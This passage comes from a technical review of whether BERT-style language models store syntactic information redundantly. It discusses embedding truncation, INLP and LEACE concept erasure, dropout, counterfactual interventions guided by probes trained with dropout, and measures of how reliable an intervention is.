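Ten separate subsets would each reach over 90% of the full accuracy, although the layer represents the bit along a single direction. Like the redundancy score, this result depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes so that one follows this direction would put the entire signal into one dimension, leaving nine of the ten subsets with none.

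### Shortened text embeddings

The language-model studies closest to this design are about text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. Search engines compare these vectors to find documents, and shorter vectors would save storage.

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that keeping only the first 25% of each vector's dimensions hardly affected the performance of several recent models on a range of tasks. Keeping random dimensions instead made no important difference, so the first dimensions aren't special. For classifying texts by sentiment, toxicity and similar categories, the first eight of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions did almost as well as the full vector. The first two scored 76.3, slightly more than all 1,024 dimensions of the older model E5-large.

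Other tasks need more dimensions. Reducing gte-Qwen2 to 512 dimensions lowered its document retrieval score by about 1.5 points, and the score fell steadily with fewer dimensions. The loss also depends on the model. With 128 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points when grouping texts by topic, while E5-large lost about 13.

In 2025, Takeshita and others found that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did little harm to retrieval or classification, according to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026). The discarded half is also a random half, so on average it should perform as well as the half that was kept. This is the nearest equivalent to cutting BERT's embeddings in two, but it measures task performance and does not show which linguistic information the halves share.

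Good retrieval performance from either half of the dimensions doesn't require the halves to duplicate information. A search engine typically ranks documents by cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products (after adjusting for the vectors' lengths). Because there are many products, a random half of them gives a good estimate of the total, even if no two dimensions encode the same information.

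Kisako and colleagues combined shorter vectors with coarser rounding of each number. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, they reduced storage to 1/1,024 of the original, and the classification score fell only from 89.5 to 88.6. But its developers trained the model so that the first dimensions would work on their own, so the result is poor evidence that the remaining dimensions hold copies. gte-Qwen2 is a better test because it was not trained this way. Cutting its vectors to 256 dimensions made little difference to classification, topic grouping or similarity ratings, but retrieval was already worse at 1,024 dimensions.

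So few dimensions may be enough partly because the vectors don't vary in many independent ways. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated the number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension, from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 11 with instructions for topic grouping, 22 for classification and 32 to 38 for retrieval and similarity. If vectors vary in only 22 ways, a few dozen well-spread numbers may determine a vector's position, and it needn't matter much which numbers they are. The full list of 3,584 numbers would then be redundant as a description of the vector, but a linguistic property could still correspond to just one of the 22 ways.

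### Two or three dimensions of a fine-tuned BERT

Fukuhata and Kano (2025) report the most extreme result in *Few Dimensions are Enough*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language-understanding tasks, using the full 768-number vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. They restricted the final classifier to two or three dimensions only when testing the model. They tried between 1% and 5% of the 294,528 possible pairs of dimensions, picked the best on validation data and scored them on separate test data.

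The best pair of dimensions reached 94.2% accuracy on movie-review sentiment, compared with 94.8% for the full vector, and 89.0% on recognizing duplicate questions, compared with 90.1%. The gap was larger for inference between sentences, where the best pair reached 75.1% and the full vector 83.2%. Good sets can't be very rare, because the best of just 75 random triples reached 94.3% on sentiment.

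Picking the best of thousands of pairs shows only that one small set of dimensions is sufficient. However, Fukuhata and Kano also list scores for pairs drawn from the five most effective dimensions of each task, and some of these pairs have no dimension in common. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, dimensions 223 and 313 scored 58.8 and dimensions 16 and 83 scored 54.3, while all 768 dimensions together scored 53.1 (the score is a correlation multiplied by 100). Two separate pairs each did at least as well as the full vector, which is direct evidence of redundancy. Some pairs of "effective" dimensions did poorly, though, such as 120 and 704, which together reached only 68.1% on sentiment.

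These dimensions repeat the answer to the task. During fine-tuning, the new classifier reads every dimension, and training can push all of them towards values that favour the right answer. The answer to a yes-or-no task is only one bit, so many dimensions may end up carrying that same bit. Fukuhata and Kano's results fit this explanation. When they froze BERT and trained only two new layers on top of it, the CoLA score fell to zero and sentiment accuracy to 78.4%. Most of the repeated information was therefore not easy to read from the vector before fine-tuning. The study provides little evidence on whether the original BERT stores syntax in several places.

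### Removing one direction at a time

Instead of discarding dimensions, an experimenter can remove directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to remove unwanted information such as gender from embeddings. For a property with two values, each round has two steps. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, whose weights form a vector w, and then removes the component of every embedding z along w:

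z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

The classifier can no longer tell any two embeddings apart. A new classifier, trained on the altered embeddings, may still find the property in another direction, so the experimenter repeats the training and removal until no linear classifier beats guessing. Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated 7,500 male-associated words from 7,500 female-associated ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. They conclude that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

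It is tempting to count the rounds as copies, but a single edit can achieve the same result. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive a formula that removes all the linear information about a property while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It works by making the covariance between every dimension and the property zero. For a property with two values, this means giving both groups the same average embedding. If δ is the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings (with Σ⁺ its inverse, or pseudo-inverse), the edit is

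z′ = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

The fraction is a single number for each embedding, so the formula changes each embedding only by a multiple of δ, which makes it a rank-one edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued property, once the embeddings have been rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. For a property with more values, such as parse depth treated as a set of categories, the maximum is one fewer than the number of values.

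Two small examples show why neither method counts copies. In the first example, the bit s, which is +1 or −1, lies on the diagonal, so both dimensions contain it with independent noise, as in the rotation example of the previous section. In the second example, dimension 1 is s plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and dimension 2 is the same noise without s.

| Embedding | Redundancy score R, in nats | INLP rounds | LEACE edits |
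|---|---|---|---|
| Bit in both dimensions, independent noise of 0.2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit in the first dimension only, shared noise | −0.36 | 2 | 1 |

In the first embedding, the best classifier adds the two dimensions. Removing that direction leaves only their difference, which is noise, so a single round removes both copies. In the second, the best classifier subtracts one dimension from the other and recovers s exactly. Removing that direction leaves their sum, s plus twice the noise, from which a second classifier still predicts s correctly 69% of the time. INLP therefore needs more rounds for the embedding with no second copy than for the one with two copies.

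In the second case, LEACE removes the bit in one edit because it can read the bit along one direction and subtract it along another. It finds s from the difference between the dimensions, then subtracts s only from the first, which leaves the same noise in both.

The second round of INLP does find a real trace of the bit. With the difference and the sum as axes instead of the original dimensions, R would be about +0.11. So the number of rounds describes the embedding along axes determined by the classifiers, and gives little information about how many of the model's own dimensions hold the property.

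The GloVe experiment illustrates this. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the male- and female-associated words by their position along one direction, from "she" to "he". That direction alone defines the two groups, and the other directions found in later rounds correlate with it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the direction between the two groups' averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds in *Null It Out*.

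Linear removal can also miss a copy of the information. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. LEACE would not change the dimension described earlier, whose absolute value, but not its sign, shows whether a word is deep. LEACE equalizes the groups' averages, and both groups already average zero on that dimension.

Counting sufficient sets would require deleting dimensions instead of directions. For parse depth, one could find the best 35 dimensions, delete them, search for the best 35 of the remaining 733, and continue until accuracy on held-out sentences drops. The number of good sets found this way would be a minimum, because a different sequence of choices might produce more. The count would still depend on the model's axes, but Tucker and colleagues used the same axes for their split.

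### Dropout as a possible cause

Dropout is the standard explanation for why a network might learn several copies of the same information. At each training step, dropout sets a random subset of activations to zero, so the network can't rely on any one of them. At a 10% rate, information encoded in only one activation is missing in one step out of ten. If two activations each encode the information, it is missing in only one step out of a hundred. The original BERT used a 10% rate, so dropout could explain redundancy in its embeddings.

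In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained BERT models with 10% dropout and with no dropout, then edited facts in both using two methods. MEND converts the training signal for a new fact into a change to the model's weights, while ReFT adjusts the embeddings. MEND succeeded slightly more often in the model without dropout, and ReFT did equally well in both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store "multiple independent copies of facts", which are harder to edit.

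They did not measure the copies, however. MEND's success rate was above 99% with or without dropout, so dropout hindered editing at most slightly. Knowledge might also be harder to edit because it is more spread out, without being duplicated. Their facts concern relations between things in the world, so parse depth might behave differently.

Fukuhata and Kano seem to contradict them, having found similar redundancy with and without dropout. On a task of recognizing paraphrases, slightly more pairs of dimensions performed well with dropout, but the difference was small. But the two studies varied dropout at different stages of training:

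| Study | Stage at which dropout varied | What the researchers measured | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pretraining of BERT | Success in editing facts | Slightly lower with one method, none with the other |
| Fukuhata and Kano | Fine-tuning of BERT | Accuracy of random pairs of dimensions | Slightly more good pairs |
| Nanda and colleagues | Pretraining of an image model | Accuracy of random subsets | Almost none |

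Fukuhata and Kano turned dropout off during fine-tuning, but they started from the released BERT, which had already been pretrained with dropout. Their result shows that fine-tuning doesn't need dropout to produce or preserve the redundancy they measured. It leaves open whether dropout in pretraining contributed to that redundancy.

Nanda and colleagues came closest to a proper test of whether dropout causes redundancy, because they varied dropout in pretraining and measured redundancy itself. They trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80% and expected more redundancy at higher rates, but it hardly changed. Penalizing correlations between dimensions also made little difference. They suggest that redundancy may be inevitable in a sufficiently wide layer. Their results count against dropout as the main cause, at least for image models and for their broad measure of redundancy.

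Testing the explanation for syntax would be fairly easy, because Liu and colleagues have released their pretrained BERT models, with and without dropout. One could train probes for parse depth on each model's full embeddings and on random halves of their dimensions. If dropout creates copies of the information, the gap in performance between the half and full embeddings should be smaller in the model trained with dropout.

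## Whether the model uses the copies

Redundant encoding matters most to researchers who want to know whether a model uses syntax. They alter the syntactic information in the model's embeddings and check whether the output changes. Tucker and colleagues developed their redundancy test to explain a case in which the output hardly changed.

### Counterfactual embeddings

The negative result came from Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, who worked with sentences that have two valid parses. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can continue with "was", if only the dog was falling, or with "were", if the boy was falling too. Their procedure had four steps:

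1. Run the sentence through the first few layers of the model and record its embeddings.
2. Pass the embeddings through a trained probe and measure how far the predicted parse is from one of the two valid parses.
3. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the embeddings by gradient descent to reduce that error.
4. Put the altered embeddings back into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the original.

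The altered embedding is called a counterfactual embedding because it represents what the embedding would have been if the sentence had the chosen parse. A model that uses syntax should favour "were" after an edit towards one parse and "was" after an edit towards the other.

The larger version of the original BERT behaved this way with probes for tree distance. With a three-layer distance probe, editing the embeddings in layers 6 to 14 toward the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. Edits made through a depth probe had no consistent effect.

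A BERT fine-tuned to answer questions gave much weaker results. In one test, the model had to answer "Who was desperate?" about the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the politician." The answer should include the women under one parse but not the other. However, the answer depended more on the layer at which the experimenters inserted the edit than on the parse. The probes read this model's embeddings accurately, and the altered embeddings produced the intended trees. Tucker and colleagues therefore suggested that the model might not use the syntactic information their probes detected, but acknowledged they could not prove this.

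### The two-copy example

In 2022, Tucker and colleagues proposed another explanation, using the earlier example of an embedding that holds one syntactic vector twice. A probe can predict the parse perfectly from either copy, so its training doesn't stop it from using only the second. The model's later layers may use only the first.

A small version with numbers shows what happens. Let each copy be a single number, +1 for one parse and −1 for the other, so that the embedding starts at (1, 1). The probe multiplies the copies by weights of 0 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 1. To change the parse, the experimenter wants the probe's output p to be −1 and minimizes the squared error (p + 1)². The gradient with respect to the embedding is

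2(p + 1) × (0, 1) = (0, 4)

The first entry is zero because the probe does not use the first copy. Gradient descent therefore changes only the second copy and stops at (1, −1). The probe now detects the other parse, but the model still reads 1 from the first copy and gives the same answer as before. The experiment gives a false negative because the edit missed the copy of the syntactic information that the model uses.

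The argument doesn't require exact copies. It works whenever the probe can do its job without the dimensions that the model relies on.

### How dropout probes work

Tucker and colleagues wanted a probe that uses every informative part of the embedding. They argue that such a probe must use all the dimensions from which the model gets its syntax, so an edit made with the probe will affect them. They considered training many probes, each on a different subset of dimensions, and approximated this by putting a dropout layer in front of a single probe. During training, the layer set a randomly chosen fraction α of the embedding's dimensions to zero, with a new selection for each batch. They switched dropout off before using the probe to edit embeddings.

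The two-number example shows why dropout spreads the probe's weights. Take α = 0.4 and the usual form of dropout, which scales up the surviving inputs to compensate for the missing ones. A probe that uses only one copy outputs zero whenever that copy is dropped, which happens 40% of the time, so its average squared error is at least 0.4. A probe that gives each copy a weight of 0.375 has an average squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible. Without dropout, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error, including (0, 1).

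With equal weights, the gradient is the same for both copies, so the edit changes both and the model's answer changes too.

The real probes were networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Tucker and colleagues trained separate probes for depth and distance at each layer of each model, with five random seeds and values of α from 0 to 0.9. They stopped each edit when the probe's error fell to a chosen level, which they call the counterfactual loss. A lower level requires more steps of gradient descent.

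### Results in the masked and question-answering models

The experimenters built their test sentences from templates. For example, the 243 sentences in the first row below come from one template with five slots and three possible words for each slot.

| Model | Ambiguity | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | Coordination | "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall." | 243 |
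| Original BERT | Object or subject | "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran." | 150 |
| Question answering | Coordination | "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" | 256 |
| Question answering | Relative clause | "I saw the women and the men who were tall. Who was tall?" | about 190 |
| Question answering | Prepositional phrase | "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" | 256 |

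In the original BERT, standard distance probes changed the output in the expected direction, as they had in 2021, and dropout made the effect larger. Dropout made more difference for depth probes, which had little or no effect without it and a clear effect at α = 0.4. The depth result is the most relevant to the redundancy test, because that test also uses parse depth.

Adding dropout to the probes made the question-answering model respond to the interventions as well. On the coordination sentences, switching between parses at layer 2 changed the probability of the answer by at most 2 percentage points with a standard distance probe, but by about 20 points with a dropout rate of α = 0.5. With depth probes, every positive dropout rate produced larger effects than no dropout on all three sets of sentences.

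The 2022 results differ from those of 2021 for other reasons besides redundancy. In 2022, the experimenters trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. They report that the standard distance probe's small effect shrank when they went back to 30, so some of the original failure was due to undertrained probes. They also used the smaller BERT-base, and the largest effects came from coordination sentences, which hadn't been tried on the question-answering model in the earlier study. The effects were smaller on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which were tested in both studies. The fairest evidence for dropout is therefore the comparison within the 2022 study, where the probes differ only in α.

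Dropout made the probes worse at parsing. Distance probes ranked the distances between words less accurately, and depth probes identified the root less often. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the larger effects did not come from dropout preventing overfitting or otherwise making the probes more accurate.

### No effect in the inference models

The experimenters also tested two models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One was the NLI model from the redundancy measurements, and the other had additional training on HANS, a dataset designed to detect reliance on shallow cues such as shared words. A typical prompt paired "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with a second sentence stating that the keys are green. Both models predicted that the second sentence follows, whichever parse the experimenters wrote into the embeddings. With distance probes,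 the probabilities never shifted by more than 1 percentage point at any dropout rate.

Redundancy between the halves can't explain this difference between models, because the NLI model's redundancy score was about as high as the original BERT's. The NLI model may not use either copy. But a change in probability is a poor measure of an edit's effect when one answer already has nearly all the probability. A fall from 99.9% to 99.1% is less than 1 percentage point, yet it makes the other answers nine times as likely. Tucker and colleagues don't give the starting probabilities, so the edits may have had an effect that this measure doesn't show.

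A second test used 486 HANS prompts, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced", and wrote the correct parse into the first sentence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for the NLI model and 99% for the model trained on HANS. The 99% result provides little evidence because that model had almost no room to improve. Writing in a wrong parse would have been more informative.

### Injecting the correct parse

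If the question-answering model uses syntax, giving it the correct parse should help it answer. Tucker and colleagues tested this with 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but it would be the keys if "was" were "were". They used distance probes to write the correct parse into the layer-4 embeddings. This typically improved the model's answers, usually by more with dropout.

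They chose layer 4 using a separate validation set and report exact scores for that set. The table shows F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Dropout rate α | Loss 0.3 (smallest edit) | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.05 (largest edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
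| 0.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 67.2 |

The best score with dropout is only 2.4 points above the best without it. For exactly correct answers, the best scores are 65.6% with dropout and 62.5% without. Nearly all the percentages of exact answers are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the validation set had 64 prompts and that dropout added two correct answers. The main test was larger, but the gain from dropout is still weaker evidence than the 20-point shift.

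In the last row, the score falls by more than 8 points as the edits get larger. The same thing happened in the main test, where the highest dropout rates did worse at the lowest counterfactual losses. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits produced embeddings unlike any the model normally computes.

### Whether larger effects show redundancy

According to the two-copy argument, dropout probes will have larger effects if the embeddings are redundant. But larger effects alone would not establish redundancy, because dropout changes more than the number of copies an edit reaches, and those other changes could also make the effects larger.

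Training the probe with dropout may make the edits longer. For a linear probe with weights w, the shortest edit that changes the output by an amount c has length c/‖w‖, and dropout tends to reduce ‖w‖ because it penalizes large weights. In the two-number example, the standard probe's edit moves the embedding from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a distance of 2. The dropout probe's output starts at only 0.75, but to lower it to −1, the edit has to move both copies to −1.33, a distance of 3.3. Moving both copies from 1 to −1 would be a distance of only 2.8.

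The real probes aren't linear, but the same problem could arise, especially since the dropout probes were less accurate and edits made with them still had to reach the same counterfactual loss. Tucker and colleagues do not report how far the edits moved the embeddings or compare edits of equal length, so the 20-point shift could partly reflect larger edits in the same direction.

Longer edits are also more likely to move an embedding outside the normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often do this. They call the change harmless if later layers don't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates normally dormant pathways. In the pernicious case, the output changes through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

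Tucker and colleagues' measure of effect partly guards against this. It is the difference between the outputs for two opposite parses, so damage that affects both equally cancels out. Random damage would also be unlikely to shift the output towards "were" for the plural parse and "was" for the singular parse across hundreds of sentences. The results are therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but an edit could still shift the output in the expected direction by changing a different property that correlates with the parse.

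Dropout could encourage such changes. Suppose one dimension encodes a word's depth exactly, another encodes its position in the sentence, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. A standard linear probe for depth uses only the first. With dropout at α = 0.4, the best weights are 0.48 for depth and 0.25 for position, because position is a useful substitute when dropout removes depth. If the model uses position and ignores depth, a test with the standard probe correctly shows no effect, but a test with the dropout probe shows one, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model uses depth.

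The two dimensions in this example share information about depth, so the embedding is redundant in the sense of overlap. Therefore, even when redundancy explains the larger effect, the effect does not necessarily show that the model uses syntax.

The study of game-playing agents gives mixed support to the redundancy explanation. Tucker and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 51% accuracy. An intervention that wrote in whether each image showed an animal or a vehicle raised accuracy to 53% with a standard linear probe and 54% with dropout. For simulated cars at a junction, dropout made no difference, although the redundancy score was positive. Standard probes had already raised the share of trials without a collision from 86% without intervention to more than 99%, leaving almost no room for improvement. At α = 0.9, the collision-free rate fell to 94%.

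The grid-world game is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The experimenters gave the child a false location, so the parent never found it. They then wrote the true location into the child's internal state, which raised the success rate from zero to as much as 80%. But when they intervened for only one or two time steps, low dropout rates seemed to give worse results than no dropout, and only rates above 0.5 gave better ones. If dropout's only effect were to make the edit reach more copies, low rates should not have made the results worse. Tucker and colleagues call this surprising and leave it to future work.

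### How reliable the edits are

An experimenter can check an edit directly by measuring what it changed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures. Completeness is the extent to which the edit gave the target property its new value. Selectivity is the extent to which it left other properties alone. They read both from validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edits. If P is the validation probe's distribution over the property's values after the edit and P* is the intended one, then

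completeness = 1 − ½ Σ |P(v) − P*(v)|

Selectivity is based on the same kind of distance, measured between the validation probe's distributions for another property before and after the edit and rescaled to a score from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures. It is low if either measure is low, so an edit that changes nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

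Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was the number of the nearest noun, "keys", which should not affect the verb. These are the results for the final layer:

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
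| Gradient descent through a non-linear probe (three versions) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Linear shift to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Linear removal (INLP and RLACE) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

Tucker and colleagues' method belongs in the first row. In the final layer, such edits had most of their intended effect but also changed the grammatical number of the wrong noun. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), methods like theirs make it hard to tell whether the output changed because the model uses the target property or because the edit damaged something else.

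The results from the earlier layers are more favourable to Tucker and colleagues. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable type in layers 1 to 9, and at layer 4, where Tucker and colleagues injected their parses, two of the three versions had the best results of any method in any layer. However, Canby and colleagues limited how far an edit could move each dimension, which the dropout study did not, and they tested a two-valued property instead of a whole parse tree.

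They also found that the most reliable edits were not always those with the largest effect on behaviour. Raising the limit on gradient-based edits beyond the most reliable setting made the model's verb choices even worse but reduced selectivity. A larger effect can therefore come from a less precise edit, which is the concern with dropout probes. Nobody seems to have measured the completeness and selectivity of edits made through dropout probes.

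A probe may also be the wrong guide for editing embeddings, because its boundary between two values need not match the one the model uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and edits embeddings without a probe. To change "is" to "are", the method follows the gradient of the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". On the same kind of agreement sentences, it reached a reliability of 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for the small model Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.61 for the best probe-based methods.

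This method avoids the false negative in the two-copy example, because the gradient runs through whichever copy the model uses. But it can't show that a model uses syntax, since it is designed to change the output whether or not the model does. It could instead be used to run the experiment in reverse, by editing the embedding until the model prefers "were" to "was" and then checking whether separate probes on each half detect the plural parse. If only one probe did, the model would probably rely on that half.

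### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test directly whether the model uses the copies, an experimenter could train one probe on the first 384 dimensions of the embedding and another on the last 384, then edit the first half, the second half, or both.

| How the model uses the halves | Effect of editing the first half | Effect of editing the second half | Effect of editing both |
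|---|---|---|---|
| It uses only the first half's copy | Full | None | Full |
| It adds the two copies together | Partial | Partial | Full |
| It uses neither copy | None | None | None |

The first row is the case Tucker and colleagues have in mind. In the second row, a standard probe that reads only one copy would still have some effect, so redundancy would explain a weak effect but not the lack of any effect.

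The table is a fair guide only if the experimenter controls for the length of the edits. Changing two copies moves the embedding about 1.4 times as far as changing one, so the combined edit might have a larger effect for that reason alone. Random edits of each length would show how much the output changes from movement alone. Validation probes for word position, part of speech and grammatical number would show what else the edit changed. The same controls would improve the original comparison. If edits made with dropout probes still had much larger effects than equally long and equally selective edits made with standard probes, the redundancy explanation would be considerably stronger.

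Editing one half also makes the copies contradict each other, which may never happen in normal use. Replacing a half with its average value, or with the same half from an unrelated sentence, would test whether the other half can serve as a backup, without inserting a false parse.

Even an edit that changes both halves of an embedding can miss other copies. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that after a property is linearly removed at one layer, probes can often recover it at a later one. Information about a word's place in the tree may also have spread to other tokens, which no split of a single embedding can detect. In the question-answering experiments, Tucker and colleagues changed only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence, not those of the question. By the middle layers, the question's embeddings may already contain information about the sentence, which would fit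 their finding that edits usually had larger effects in earlier layers.

### Probe accuracy and syntactic performance

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more accurate syntax probes are better at grammar, as one might expect if models use the syntax that probes detect. It covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

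Three kinds of syntactic probe failed to predict the BLiMP scores. For Hewitt and Manning's distance probe, the fit explained about 5% of the variation between models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to was the only one of 13 grammatical phenomena that had a significant relationship with any of these probes. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax also predicted performance on one of the other phenomena.

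Agarwal and colleagues then checked, for each sentence in four difficult sets, whether the probe found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the sets, either the probe or the model was right and the other wrong in about 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

Exact copies would not explain these results, because if the probe read one copy and the model used an identical one, both would be accurate on the same sentences and their scores should rise and fall together. The mismatch fits better with a model that uses different information from the probe, or that has the right parse but makes its mistakes later. Partial overlap between two imperfect encodings is also possible. The study includes no interventions, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations, and with only 32 models, they can't rule out a modest relationship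 between the scores. They do show that a good probe score is weak evidence of good grammar. Therefore, even if a probe can read depth from both halves of an embedding, that is little evidence of what the model does with it.

### Redundancy between attention heads

*Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) looks for redundancy in attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In "He sat on the chair", the dependency tree links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads follow single links, such as the one between "sat" and "chair". Others connect "sat" directly to "on", which is two links away in the tree. The model could use either kind of head to work out how "on the chair" attaches to the verb.

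The experimenters ranked all the heads in GPT-2 XL by how often their strongest attention matched each route, and disabled the top 10% for one route, for the other, or for both. To disable a head, they spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, leaving only its weight on the first token unchanged. They measured the loss on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use broad context to predict the last word of a passage.

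| Heads disabled in GPT-2 XL | Loss on BLiMP, in points | Loss on LAMBADA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single-link route | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Two-link route | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than those from disabling the same number of random heads. So the heads matter to the model's output, which a probe cannot show.

It is less clear whether the routes back each other up. If they did, disabling either one would do little harm, and disabling both would do much more. On BLiMP, the joint loss is 0.95 points higher than the sum of the separate losses, which is 6.16. On LAMBADA, the excess is 3.12. The true excess may be larger, because some heads are on both lists and the sum counts their contribution twice. This suggests some backup, but disabling the two-link route alone causes most of the damage. The excess may also arise because a model deteriorates faster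 as it loses more heads of any kind. One could test this by disabling two random groups of heads, separately and together, and checking whether their joint loss also exceeds the sum.

The result also varies between relations and models. For loosely attached clauses, such as the second half of "Just go here, it's simply amazing", disabling the chosen heads did about as much harm as disabling random ones. Sashida and colleagues caution that attention weights may not reflect what influences a model's decisions.

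A model can have redundant attention heads without having redundant embedding dimensions. Two heads can detect the same syntactic link and write it into the same dimensions of an embedding, so that the model stores it only once. A single head can also write the link into both halves of the embedding, which creates two copies. Disabling a head removes a source of information for every token that receives its output, whereas editing half an embedding changes the information stored for one token at one layer. Sashida and colleagues' experiment therefore supports the idea that language models have several ways to obtain the same syntactic information, but it can't show whether BERT's later layers use the first half of an embedding, the second half or both.
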